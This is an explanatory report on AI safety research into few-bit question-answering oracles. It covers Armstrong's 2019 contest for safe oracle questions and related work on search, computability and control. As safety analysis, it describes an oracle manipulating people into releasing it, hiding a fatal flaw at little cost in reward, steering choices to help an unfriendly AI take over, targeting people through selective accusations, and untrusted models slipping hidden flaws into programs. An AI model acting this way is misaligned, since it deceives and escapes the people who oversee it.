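# Useful Work from AI Oracles That Answer in a Few Bits

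## What a few-bit oracle is and what its answers can carry

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. It has no robot arms, bank account or internet connection, and people decide what to do with its answers. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this design as one response to the danger that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, might pursue flawed goals.

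A low-bandwidth oracle, or few-bit oracle, must also choose its reply from a short fixed list, called the answer list, that people or a simple program wrote before anyone asked the question. In the extreme case, the list contains only yes and no.

Only the oracle's output is restricted. A drug company could give it every published paper on a disease, the raw data from its own trials and a month of computing time, and get back one word. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, Armstrong considered restricting the input as well and judged it less useful. A very capable system can infer a great deal from any question and even a little accompanying data, and people cannot measure how much they have given away in the way they can count the bits of an answer.

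The word "oracle" has an older meaning in computability theory, where it is an imaginary black box that instantly solves some class of problems, possibly one that no computer could solve, according to the online encyclopedia Arbital. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) also uses "domain-specific oracle" more narrowly, for a component that a larger system consults, such as an algebra program. In this report, "oracle" always means an AI that only answers questions.

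### Why people proposed shrinking the output

An oracle in a sealed box can still talk, and it may be able to persuade someone to release it. Armstrong recounts five informal games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. Each gatekeeper stood to earn $10 by refusing, but Yudkowsky got out in three of the games. Five games with small stakes are weak evidence, but Yudkowsky could use only argument, and Armstrong expects a more capable system to have better arguments.

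His remedy was to leave the oracle less room for argument by limiting its replies to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so that it would need far longer to manipulate anyone. He warned that many small answers can add up to a hidden message, so the number of questions matters as well as the length of each reply. He also warned that the content of a short answer can still steer people if they act on it.

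*Leakproofing the Singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012) proposes a confinement protocol built on "safe questions", which a human could answer unaided given enough time. In its example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and no reason to prefer either. The AI says which to try first. If exactly one of them works, choosing blindly takes four and a half years on average to reach a cure and a correct answer takes three, so a one-bit answer saves a year and a half on average. However, few important decisions are between two equally likely options that people could settle without help, and nothing in the protocol stops its users from relaxing it once the answers prove useful.

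Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, made the argument more exact by modelling the oracle as an agent that picks whichever output brings it the most reward. They assumed the worst case, in which at least one possible output, *e*, would lead people to release the oracle, and release brings the highest reward of all. An unrestricted oracle then always outputs *e*. Their low-bandwidth design removes *e* by limiting the oracle to a list *L* of permitted answers, from which people leave out anything that might lead to release. To let the oracle answer more freely, people can instead estimate *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit only shorter messages.

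This design doesn't improve the oracle's motives, and the oracle would still choose *e* if *e* were on the list. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the list and of the box, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume is perfect. They give no method for measuring *K*, and they accept that doubt about it may force people to make *L* much smaller than they would like.

### Counting bits

A bit is the information in one yes/no answer. Choosing one item from a list of *N* takes log2(*N*) bits, where log2(*N*) is the power of 2 that gives *N*:

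- 2 options take 1 bit
- 16 options take 4 bits
- 1,000 options take about 10 bits
- 1,000,000 options take about 20 bits

Each extra bit doubles the number of items an oracle can choose among, so twenty yes/no answers are enough to single out one item in a million. By comparison, a page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits at the usual eight bits per character.

We can use the same arithmetic to assess the danger. An oracle with 10 bits of output can send only about a thousand different messages, so people can read them all beforehand and check that each is harmless. There are far too many possible pages of text to check in the same way.

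The count of possible responses has to include everything the oracle controls. If the oracle can decline to answer a yes/no question, it has three possible responses, which can carry about 1.6 bits. If it can choose which second of a minute to reply in, its timing alone can carry almost 6 bits, more than the 4 bits carried by a choice among 16 options. People can close the timing channel by releasing every answer at a time they fixed in advance.

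The number of bits an oracle needs to choose an option doesn't depend on how long the options are. Suppose engineers have drawn up sixteen bridge designs, each 300 pages long. The oracle can choose one with a 4-bit answer because the engineers already have all sixteen designs in full. It contributes only the choice, so it cannot give them a seventeenth design.

### What an answer is worth

Bits measure how much information an oracle can convey, but not how useful that information is. We define the worth of an answer as the expected payoff with it minus the expected payoff without it, where the expected payoff is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

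If one of 16 options pays $1 million and the rest pay nothing, a blind pick has an expected payoff of $62,500. A reliable 4-bit answer raises the payoff to $1 million, so the answer is worth $937,500. If the oracle is right only 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 and the answer is worth $837,500. An imperfect oracle keeps most of its value here, and that value falls to zero only when the oracle is right one time in 16, no better than a blind pick.

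Those figures depend on how well people would have done alone. An expert who already finds the right option half the time has an expected payoff of $500,000, and the 90% oracle adds $400,000. If people can test each option for $10,000, they can test all sixteen for $160,000 and be sure of the million, so even a perfect oracle saves them at most $160,000. The figures also depend on whether the winning option is on the list. If the chance of that is 50%, a perfect oracle brings in only $500,000 on average.

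A hostile oracle could do worse than a blind pick by always naming a losing option. In this example that costs $62,500 compared with a blind pick, since the worst option pays nothing. But if one of the 16 options led to a $10 million accident, the oracle could choose it with the same 4 bits. So whoever writes the list has to be able to accept the outcome of every option on it.

A figure like 90% could come from a test Armstrong suggested, in which people give an oracle questions they could answer themselves with enough effort, then check a random sample of its answers, say a thousand. They must draw the sample after the oracle has replied, because an oracle that recognised a test question might answer it differently. The method works for the kind of question in the sample, but gives much weaker grounds for trusting answers to questions that nobody could have checked.

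### When the answer changes the outcome

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the answer list is half of the question. The other half is the rule that turns later events into a reward. In their stock-picking example, *L* is a list of companies and the question is which company's stock will do best over the next week. The reward for naming company *o* is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is most naturally the rank of the chosen stock at the end of the week. With 16 companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best stock, 0.8 for the fourth best and 0 for the worst.

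An episode runs from one question until the oracle is rewarded for its answer. The reward must depend only on that episode, or the oracle might gain by giving a series of replies that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

During the week, people trade on the answer. Suppose that if the oracle stayed silent, stock A would rise 5%, stock B 4% and stock C 1%, and that naming a stock brings in buyers who push it up another 3 percentage points. If the oracle names A, A rises 8% and comes first. If it names B, B rises 7% and beats A's 5%. Both answers earn the full reward, so an oracle with some purpose of its own could choose between them to serve that purpose without losing any reward. With a push of 5 points, even C would come first if the oracle named it.

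These are self-fulfilling answers: they become true, or come to look best, because the oracle gave them. Armstrong and O'Rourke's test is meant to screen out the questions that invite them. They call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer stays the best once people know the oracle's answer. In symbols, with ∅ for a blank reply:

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

The left side is the answer with the highest expected reward if the oracle says nothing, and the right side is the answer with the highest expected reward if it replies. In the stock example, the question passes if naming a stock moves it by less than 1 point, the gap between A and B. The safest questions have answers that don't depend on whether anyone hears them, such as whether a large number is prime.

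Even a one-bit answer can help cause the event it predicts. If depositors trust an oracle and it answers yes to "Will this bank fail within a month?", the answer can start a run that makes the bank fail. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this "performativity" and includes it among the basic difficulties with the idea of an oracle that makes predictions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with it directly. The oracle earns a reward only on rare, randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system scores that answer against what later happens. Since nobody can react to an unread answer, the highest-scoring answer is a forecast of what would happen if the oracle had said nothing.

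In one experiment, a small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed profit. When the public saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network trained only on cases where the prediction was hidden. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the public ones, because it had learned what each company would earn if nobody saw the prediction.

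Scoring the forecaster on public outcomes would have rewarded a different forecast for the same company. A public forecast of 10.5 comes out exactly right, because the company then earns 70% of the 6 it would have earned by itself plus 60% of the forecast, or 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. That is 75% more than it would have earned by itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke built this feedback in by hand, so their experiment shows how a measure of accuracy that looks sound can reward such a forecast, but not how strong the effect is in real markets.

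With a counterfactual oracle, somebody must find out the true answer even when the oracle's answer is hidden. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, people have to try the treatment without having read the oracle's answer. Users of a low-bandwidth oracle can read every answer, and on a question that passes the test, it gives the same answer a counterfactual oracle would. Good questions of this kind are hard enough to find that a public contest offered prizes for them in 2019.

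A few-bit oracle's usefulness for a given task depends on who writes the options, how people check the answer, and how many bits the answer takes. The answer can be no better than the best option on the list, and somebody has to write that option. People can check a proposed factor of a large number with one division, but the choice of a research team to fund may be hard to judge even years later. One bit is enough to choose between two drafts, and about twenty bits are enough to pick one candidate out of a million, but people who split a long answer into parts need a way to check each part before they ask for the next.

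## The 2019 prize contest for good oracle questions

On 31 July 2019, Stuart Armstrong announced the contest on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems safe. He offered $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful to put to an oracle (Armstrong, 2019, *Contest*). Of this, $350 was for the best low-bandwidth question, $350 for the best counterfactual one and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. People could enter until the end of August by posting comments.

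The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Armstrong worked, had asked for oracle questions before. *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* didn't specify an oracle design, and many readers objected to the question instead of answering it. One pointed out that a question's safety depends on the oracle's design, what it knows and what people do with the answer. Another said that people must be able to check the answer even if they need the AI to find it. In 2019 Armstrong specified the two designs in advance and required every entry to explain how the oracle's answers would be scored.

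### The rules, and the entries that broke them

After reading some early entries, Armstrong added that entrants had to say how long an episode lasted and how people would calculate the outcome. The oracle ran once per episode and had to get its reward before the episode ended, even if that meant estimating the result. Entrants normally couldn't use several oracles on the same problem.

One of Armstrong's example entries, which he offered to show the format and not as a strong question, asks which of his friends will surprise him most over the next two weeks. The oracle picks from a list of friends, and Armstrong decides at the end whether it was right. He estimated the answer at about three bits, enough to pick one of eight friends.

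Many entries had no list of possible answers. One person proposed asking the oracle for the most important question to put to it, in under 100 words. A hundred words of English take about 4,800 bits. In the comments on *Contest*, Armstrong replied that such questions couldn't be put to a low-bandwidth oracle and would be highly dangerous to put to a counterfactual one with unrestricted output.

Other entries had a short list of possible answers but could not be scored soon enough. One asked which explanation of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations, is most likely. The main candidates would fit in two or three bits, but nobody knows when the evidence will come in. Another entry could be scored, but only very slowly. It asked which prison company's inmates would reoffend least over four years, and gave the reward after eight.

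Someone else proposed that an oracle guess the passwords to Bitcoin wallets whose owners had forgotten them. Armstrong accepted this as within the spirit of the contest, because software would paste the password in and nobody would read it. Another reader asked how it could be low-bandwidth, since people who could list the possible passwords could try them all. An oracle would be more useful for choosing among a thousand research projects that each take a year.

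Six days before the deadline, Armstrong (2019) complained in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* that some entrants clearly hadn't understood the designs, and said that every question needed an automated way of checking the answer. That is true for a counterfactual oracle, since nobody may read the answer that earns the reward. But people can read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer and judge the result themselves, and both winning low-bandwidth entries relied on human judgement.

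After almost a year of grading, Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (Armstrong, 2020). William_S, a forum member, and Wei Dai, a cryptographer, split the low-bandwidth prize. William_S proposed having the oracle criticise plans, and Dai proposed having it predict crime. Dai also won the counterfactual prize. Armstrong judged written proposals, so the awards are one expert's opinion of what might work.

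### Plan Criticism

William_S's entry, "Plan Criticism", starts with a plan for building an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues the goals its makers intended. People list lines of thought about the plan, such as open questions, possible failures and criticisms. If they list 64, the oracle can pick one with a 6-bit answer.

The oracle picks one line, and people draw another at random. They spend the same amount of time on each, perhaps two weeks, and then judge which was more useful to think about. The oracle gets its reward if they prefer its line. A line that exposes a fatal problem everyone had missed counts as very useful.

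Comparing the pick with a random one saves a lot of work. Pursuing all 64 lines would take 128 weeks, while pursuing two takes four. On average, the oracle still earns what it would have earned from a full ranking. If its pick is the *r*th most useful of *N* lines, then *N* − *r* of the other *N* − 1 lines are less useful, so it beats a random one with probability

(N − r) / (N − 1)

One of Armstrong's model entries also scores the oracle by rank, but there the oracle predicts which of a thousand companies will gain most in value, and people can rank those with almost no effort. In Plan Criticism, the best line wins every time, the tenth best wins about 86% of the time, and a line picked at random wins half the time. Random mistakes by the judges don't change which answer is best for the oracle. If they choose wrongly one time in five, the best line still wins 80% of the time and a random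 pick wins half.

Errors biased in one direction do more damage. A similar entry asked the oracle which paragraph of an alignment proposal most deserved further work, gave researchers perhaps three months to study it, and rewarded the oracle based on how they rated their own progress. A commenter warned that this would favour apparent insight over actual insight, and the reply was that the problem would remain until people could measure actual insight.

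In Plan Criticism, number 41 might lead within two weeks to a striking objection that proves wrong a month later, while number 12 leads to a dull-looking doubt that turns out to be fatal to the plan. If people give the reward after two weeks, the oracle gets the most reward by naming number 41. They could wait longer before judging, but then each answer would take more of their time. The 6-bit limit stops the oracle from writing the striking objection itself, but it can still point people to a line of thought where they are likely to come up with one.

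Another weakness of the reward is that it ignores the margin of victory. An oracle that names the second-best line still wins 62 times out of 63. If it had even a slight reason to hide a fatal flaw, it could name the second-best line and lose almost no reward. A larger reward for naming a fatal flaw than for naming an ordinary one would make the oracle lose more by hiding it.

No reward can help if nobody listed the line of thought that matters. After the contest closed, forum member John_Maxwell suggested a way round this. The oracle would come as close as it could to pinpointing the flaw by highlighting lines in the plan and perhaps up to three paragraphs from a huge collection of research papers and forum posts. He reasoned that an unforeseen problem will probably resemble one someone has already met elsewhere. Choosing three paragraphs from ten million takes about 67 bits. Users wouldn't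 need to have thought of the flaw themselves, but they would still have to work out how the paragraphs related to their plan.

### Pre-Crime 2

Wei Dai's winning entry, "Pre-Crime 2", also uses a list that nobody has to think up. The oracle's answer locates evidence of the most serious crime that someone is committing or planning. It consists of a point on the Earth and a kind of place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, or 1.5 trillion 10-metre squares. Naming one square takes just over 40 bits, and choosing among eight kinds of place takes 3 more, for a total of about 43 bits.

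The police search the place the oracle names. If they find enough evidence, they do a more thorough search of whoever it implicates, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a crime they uncover.

Nobody could read 12 trillion options, but each one is an instruction to search somewhere. People can therefore decide once whether they would accept the worst option, and use a simple rule to exclude whole categories, such as embassies. A wrong answer then results in one pointless search.

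The question is also unlikely to produce self-fulfilling answers, because the evidence already exists when the oracle replies. Dai had entered a separate version for the counterfactual oracle, which would forecast crimes and be rewarded by comparing its forecasts with a later database of crimes. He noted that this oracle couldn't predict a crime that disabled the oracle or its reward mechanism, because no reward would follow. In Pre-Crime 2 the police can interrupt the plot, so the people who give the reward are still there to do so.

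The more thorough search is a weak point, because the police might find something on almost anyone if they looked hard enough. The oracle could then be rewarded when they found a crime that had little to do with the original evidence. To measure how much the oracle helped, the police would need to know what they'd find by searching other people just as thoroughly.

A hostile oracle could also use true accusations selectively. Identifying one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits, so a 43-bit answer is enough to send the police after a particular person who has committed some crime. The oracle might accept a smaller reward to get rid of someone in its way. The 43-bit limit also doesn't restrict what a government does with the answers, and Dai said that people could use the scheme to run a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to prevent a global catastrophe.

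### Evacuation! and Overlooked Comment

"Evacuation!" asks the oracle where natural disasters will strike within some period. The oracle answers with the set of neighbourhoods to evacuate, and people reward it at the end of the period according to the evacuation's costs and benefits. Because the oracle can name any combination of neighbourhoods, its answer amounts to a yes or no for each one. With 1,000 neighbourhoods, that is 1,000 bits, as much as 125 characters of text.

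Dai entered this as a low-bandwidth question, but it has about 10^301 possible answers. People could reduce that number without losing much. If they let the oracle name at most three neighbourhoods, its answer would take about 27 bits. If the city drew up 16 evacuation plans beforehand and the oracle chose one, its answer would take 4 bits. Another entry asked only whether an earthquake of a given size would strike a given area in a given period, which takes one bit to answer.

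Evacuating a neighbourhood doesn't change a hurricane's path, so people can inspect the damage afterwards and estimate what would have happened to the residents had they stayed. But major disasters are rare in any one city, so people might go through many episodes before they learned whether the oracle was any good.

In "Overlooked Comment", the oracle picks the most overlooked comment from all those ever posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum, or a similar site. If there are a million comments, its answer takes 20 bits. A person reading one comment a minute would need about 16,700 hours to read them all, which is more than eight years of full-time work.

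People then show a group of judges the chosen comment mixed in with a few random ones, without saying which is which. The judges say how much karma (the score from readers' votes) each comment deserves. The oracle's reward is the judges' average score for the chosen comment minus its actual karma. If the comment has 2 points and the judges think it deserves 40 on average, the oracle earns 38.

Hiding the oracle's pick matters because judges who knew which comment it had chosen might look harder for merit in it. William_S's entry doesn't include this precaution, but people could add it by not telling the researchers which line of thought came from the oracle.

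The judges can still overrate a comment that is persuasive but wrong, and the oracle has a million comments to choose from. It can't compose a message of its own, because people wrote all of them before anyone asked the question. However, nobody has checked that they are all harmless, and some commenters may well have argued for letting an AI out of its box. Anyone using this list should restrict it to topics where a persuasive comment could do little damage.

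### Consequentialist

Dai remarked that his entry "Consequentialist" more or less included all his other low-bandwidth entries. In it, people list possible courses of action, and the oracle picks the one with the best consequences. People carry it out, and after some time a group of judges rates the consequences and rewards the oracle accordingly. With 16 courses of action, the answer takes 4 bits.

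A question this broad gives the oracle much more influence over its own reward. Suppose one of the 16 options is a publicity campaign that would make the judges feel optimistic without improving anything else. The oracle could get a higher reward by choosing it than by choosing an option that did more good but left the judges gloomy.

A forum member called cousin_it described a more extreme case. Suppose an AI hostile to human interests is about to take power, and one of the listed actions would stop it. If the AI would give the oracle the maximum reward after taking over, the oracle gets the most reward by steering people away from that action. A 4-bit answer is enough to do this, because people wrote the list themselves and have promised to carry out whichever action the oracle picks.

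This objection depends on the length of the episode and on who ends up controlling the reward. An oracle asked about next week's maintenance schedule has far less to gain from a change of government than one asked about national policy over ten years. Limiting Consequentialist to small actions with quick results can make it safer, but Dai's other entries already do much of that.

### List, pick, test, compare

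In all five entries, the oracle picks an item from a list made in advance, and people test the pick by acting on it or studying it. The entries differ most in what people compare the result with.

| Entry | List | Bits | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Criticism | 64 lines of thought | 6 | Two weeks' work on the pick | A random line from the list |
| Pre-Crime 2 | 12 trillion places to search | 43 | A police search | None |
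| Evacuation! | Any subset of 1,000 neighbourhoods | 1,000 | Damage by the end of the period | An estimate of what staying would have cost |
| Overlooked Comment | A million comments | 20 | Scores from judges | The comment's existing karma |
| Consequentialist | 16 courses of action | 4 | Judgement of the results | None |

People can find out whether the oracle is better than chance by comparing its picks with random ones. A good result alone isn't enough, because if a team follows the oracle's line of thought and finds a flaw, perhaps half the lines on the list would have led to one. But if they run Plan Criticism on 20 plans and the oracle's pick beats the random one 15 times, a blind picker would do that well only about 2% of the time.

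In Pre-Crime 2, a comparison with random squares would be easy to add but not very informative, since a random 10-metre square will almost never contain evidence of a serious crime. A better test would compare the oracle's picks with the police's own best leads. Consequentialist is much harder to fix, because a country can't follow two economic policies at once. A city could try one policy in some districts and a random alternative in others, but only if the policies don't affect neighbouring districts.

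The comparison also partly answers an objection from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In the discussion on Armstrong's post, Christiano criticised the habit of working out which behaviour earns the most reward and assuming the system will behave that way. He wanted arguments that training would find a system with the desired property. Dai asked whether this was an argument against the whole contest, since the rules relied on the oracle caring only about the current episode. Christiano replied that he was objecting to reasoning from incentives.

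His point applies to Plan Criticism too. An oracle might have learned during training to pick whatever line of thought the plan's writers listed first, because they usually put the best one first. It would still beat the random line much of the time, and people could measure how often without knowing why. But those measurements would be of little use for a new plan whose writers had ordered their list differently. The limit on the answer doesn't depend on what the oracle learned, so even a badly trained one can only name an item on the list.

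A question can also pair a good test with a bad reward. Forum member James_Miller proposed that the oracle choose up to seven ingredients, with percentages, from a long list of elements and compounds. People would try to make a new material from them, patent it and auction the rights, and the oracle's score would rise with the sale price. Donald Hobson replied that the winning answer would be something obviously very dangerous, because governments would bid against each other to keep it out of the others' hands. Even a correctly built low-bandwidth oracle could therefore produce a weapon if given this question.

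Another entrant submitted two versions of a project to raise public support for research into extending human life. In the counterfactual version, the oracle would predict a whole book or screenplay, and the entrant saw a risk that it would slip in subversive messages. In the low-bandwidth version, people would commission several screenplays and the oracle would rank them by expected impact. Ranking eight screenplays takes about 15 bits. The entrant accepted that the resulting film might have less impact, since the oracle could only choose among scripts that people had written.

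### Prizes for criticism, and later discussion

Armstrong gave critics $200 of the $300 for other contributions. Christiano received $50 for criticising a proposal for a counterfactual oracle to answer questions using its own answers to smaller ones. The proposal's author also received $50, and two other people received $25 each. Before the contest closed, Dai had suggested reserving money for good criticism, because people who weren't competing had no financial reason to point out flaws.

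The remaining $150 went to cousin_it for finding a flaw in counterfactual oracles. Suppose people ask an oracle to predict the most useful message they would write a week from now if it stayed silent. If they do this every week, each message can pass on information from the one after it, and so from many weeks ahead. If an unfriendly AI takes over in a later week, it can write a message that helps it come to power sooner. Dai replied that this works only if the AI is willing to sacrifice something in its own world to gain influence in another. cousin_it thought the problem was milder when the answer is a single item from a short list, as in his objection to Consequentialist.

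The contest came up again in 2026, in a discussion about letting a weak AI system consult a stronger one. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues (2026) described an experiment in which Haiku, a small Anthropic model, attempted a problem and then asked Opus, a larger model, ten yes/no questions. Haiku used the ten bits it got back to revise its answer. This closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier problem sets and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

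The researchers also ran a baseline in which Haiku answered its own questions. On the easier mathematics and science problems, Haiku did nearly as well this way as with Opus's answers, so most of the improvement there came from questioning its own work. Opus's answers mattered more on programming problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Letting Haiku ask 100 questions instead of 10 brought only small, inconsistent gains.

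Some of the failures resembled those of a bad answer list. On one algebra problem, Haiku asked about each step of its solution and Opus confirmed them all. But Haiku had set the problem up wrongly and never asked about the setup, and Opus could not point out the mistake because it could only answer yes or no.

One reader suggested using the same arrangement when people don't trust the stronger model. The weaker, trusted model would do all the work and ask the stronger one yes/no questions. The reader claimed this would make it extremely hard for the stronger model to get a hidden flaw into a program. On 5 March 2026, a commenter in this discussion recommended Armstrong's contest "for inspiration".

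Another commenter was working on the idea with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had tried something close to the contest's method, in which the trusted model writes several versions of an action and the untrusted one picks its favourite. They suspected that yes/no questions would work better, because the trusted model has to write far less. It would have to write 1,024 versions to get 10 bits from a single pick, but only ten questions to get the same amount, and it can use each answer to choose the next question.

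## Binary search: finding a hypothesis by yes/no questions

A yes/no oracle can pick out one item from a long list if each question halves the remaining items. This method is called binary search, and programmers use it to find bugs.

Suppose a program worked in January and fails in June, and its developers made 1,000 changes in between. One change caused the fault, and every later version has it. A developer tests the version that came after change 500. If it works, the faulty change came later, and if it fails, the faulty change is one of the first 500. Each further test roughly halves the remaining changes, so the search takes at most 10 tests, compared with up to 999 if the developer tests the changes one by one. Git, a program that keeps every past version of a project's code, automates the search. In one example from its manual, 675 versions remain after the current test, and Git estimates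 about 10 more steps.

The developer needs no oracle for this, because running the program shows which half contains the fault. If each test took a day, an oracle could help by naming the faulty change in a single 10-bit answer. The developer would test the version just before that change and the version that includes it. If the first works and the second fails, the oracle was right. The search then takes two days instead of ten, and the developer doesn't have to trust the oracle.

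An oracle is more useful when people can't tell which half to keep. A historian looking for a lost letter in 1,000 uncatalogued boxes can't rule out the first 500 without opening them all. An oracle that had read everything written about the collection might be able to tell her which half to search. Ten answers, each halving the remaining boxes, would leave her one box to open. If the letter isn't there, either the oracle was wrong or the letter was never in the collection, and she can't tell which.

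Ten questions is the right number when every box is equally likely. If she gives one box a 50% chance and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999, she should ask about that box first. She then needs one question half the time and 11 the other half, an average of 6. That is close to the entropy of her guesses, a measure of her uncertainty in bits, which is 5.98. Claude Shannon found a strategy that averages at most one question more than the entropy (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021, *Noisy searching*).

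### Reading off a solution

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes/no variables can take values that meet a list of conditions. For example, a hospital might have 50 nurses, each either on or off the night shift, and several hundred conditions, such as that Ana or Ben must work, or that Ben and Carla can't both work. There are 2^50 possible rotas, about 1.1 quadrillion.

The manager first asks the oracle whether any rota meets all the conditions. If so, she asks whether one exists with Ana on the shift. If the answer is yes, she puts Ana on the shift. Otherwise she leaves Ana off, since every rota that meets the conditions does the same. She adds that decision to the conditions, asks the same question about Ben, and works through the list. She has a complete rota after 51 questions, the first one plus one for each of the 50 people.

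Ordinary software can usually solve a problem of this size in a moment, so an oracle would be more useful for much larger ones. Each extra variable doubles the number of possible rotas but adds only one question. The same method can extract a mathematical proof one symbol at a time.

A simple program can check the finished rota against every condition. If no valid rota exists but the oracle answers yes at the start, the next 50 answers must lead to a rota that breaks some condition, and the program will detect this. But if a valid rota exists and the oracle answers no at the start, the manager gives up with no rota to check, so the mistake goes undetected.

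She can estimate how often this happens by planting problems. She picks a rota, writes several hundred conditions that it meets, and asks the oracle whether a solution exists, so any "no" is wrong. If the oracle answers "no" to 3 planted problems in 100, it probably makes this mistake about as often on real ones that have solutions, provided they are about as hard and it can't tell the two kinds apart.

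A false answer in the middle of the search can also go undetected. If some valid rotas include Ana and others don't, the oracle can falsely answer that none includes her, and the search can still end in a valid rota without her. If a million rotas meet the conditions, an oracle that gives false answers can steer the manager to any of them, which amounts to about 20 bits of influence over the outcome. That hardly matters for a night shift, but it would matter if the variables described an electronic circuit and one of the valid circuits had a hidden weakness. The check could miss the weakness because it covers only the conditions that somebody wrote down.

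### Seven programs and three answers

The halting problem is to determine whether a program eventually stops or runs forever, and no general method solves it for every program. Suppose an oracle could answer this question for any single program. Gasarch's *Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries* explains how to find out which of seven programs stop by asking the oracle three questions instead of seven.

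The first question is whether at least four of the seven programs ever stop. To make this a question about one program, we can write a new program that runs all seven side by side, one step of each in turn, and stops once four of them have stopped. The new program stops if and only if at least four of the originals do, so the oracle can answer the question.

Suppose people want to know which of seven programs eventually stop. They first ask the oracle whether at least four do. If the answer is yes, they ask whether at least six stop, and if it is no, whether at least two do. A third question of the same kind gives the exact number, from 0 to 7. If the number is three, they run all seven programs at once until three have stopped, and then they know that the other four never will.

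Seven programs can stop or not stop in 2^7 = 128 combinations, so the full result contains seven bits. The oracle supplied three of them, and the other four came from running the programs. Without the oracle, people could watch three programs stop and never know whether a fourth would stop the next day. The count tells them when they can stop waiting. A few bits can make a large computation useful when people could work out the answer themselves if they knew where to look or when to stop.

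The same method settles 1,000 programs with 10 questions. In general, *n* questions settle 2^n − 1 programs, as Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues explain. They also proved that no method can settle more with *n* questions, even with a more powerful oracle, so three questions are enough for seven programs but not for eight.

Gasarch, in *Bounded Queries in Computability Theory*, proves the smallest case, that one yes/no answer can't always settle whether each of two programs halts. Suppose it could. Then for any pair of programs, people could work out what they would conclude after a yes and after a no, and one of the two conclusions would be right. To settle a program X without an oracle, they could pair it with one program after another until both conclusions agreed about X. If this worked for every X, an ordinary program could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there must be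 some X about which the two conclusions never agree, whatever its partner. Only one of them can be right about X, and that conclusion must also be right about the partner. Since any program can be the partner, an ordinary program with the fact of whether X halts built in could again solve the halting problem.

The method saves questions but can take enormous computing time, since the third program might need a million years to stop. Amir and Gasarch (1988), in *Polynomial terse sets*, studied what happens when the rest of the work must be quick, meaning that its time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For satisfiability, the saving then disappears unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that. The manager of seven hospital wards can learn how many of them have a workable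 rota with three questions, but to learn which ones, she has to ask seven questions or do a long search.

Wrong answers can also ruin the method. Gasarch points out that if three programs stop and the answers indicate four, people will wait for ever for a fourth. If the answers indicate two, they will end the run too early and wrongly conclude that the third program never stops. They can confirm that a program stops by watching it stop, but their only evidence that the others never will is the oracle's count. An AI could not answer every halting question anyway, because it runs on a computer itself. At best it could replace the imaginary oracle for programs whose behaviour it could work out.

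### When some answers are wrong

Ordinary binary search cannot recover from a wrong answer, because a wrong answer makes it discard the half that contains the target. If an oracle is right 90% of the time, it has only a 12% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right.

Mathematicians have studied this problem as a guessing game, which *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) traces to Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam. In 1961 Rényi described a game in which some percentage of the answers are wrong, perhaps because the person answering misunderstands the question. In his 1976 autobiography, Ulam asked how many questions it would take to find a number between one and a million if the other player could lie once or twice.

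With no lies it takes 20 questions. With one lie it takes 25, and a counting argument shows why it can't take fewer. If somebody asks *n* questions, each number can produce *n* + 1 different series of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. Two numbers must never produce the same series, or the questioner couldn't tell them apart. So a million numbers need

1,000,000 × (n + 1) ≤ 2^n

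Suppose an oracle answers yes/no questions to identify one of a million hypotheses, and at most one of its answers may be wrong. Each hypothesis then needs its own set of answer series: one with no errors, and one for each question the oracle could get wrong. With 24 questions, the million hypotheses need 25 million different series, but only 16.8 million exist. With 25 questions, they need 26 million, and 33.6 million exist.

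Pelc proved that 25 questions are also enough, and *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) gives a short proof. One way is to start by asking for the number's 20 binary digits. That leaves 21 candidates: the number that fits every answer, and 20 others that each contradict exactly one answer. Five more questions can identify the right candidate, even if one of those five answers is the lie. Asking every question twice, and a third time if the two answers differ, can take 41 questions.

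Two lies raise the minimum to 29 questions and three lies raise it to 33. For *e* ≥ 9 lies, the minimum is 3*e* + 26, so each further lie adds three questions.

In Rényi's version, any number of answers can be wrong, and each is wrong with a fixed probability, independently of the rest. The basic method, which Dereniowski and colleagues refine, keeps a weight for every candidate. Suppose the oracle is right 90% of the time. After each answer, the questioner multiplies the weight of every candidate that fits it by 0.9 and the weight of every other candidate by 0.1. The questioner then chooses a question that splits the total weight roughly in half, and stops when one candidate has nearly all of it. A wrong answer lowers the true candidate's share of the weight, but later answers can raise it again.

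If each answer is wrong with probability *p*, it carries 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

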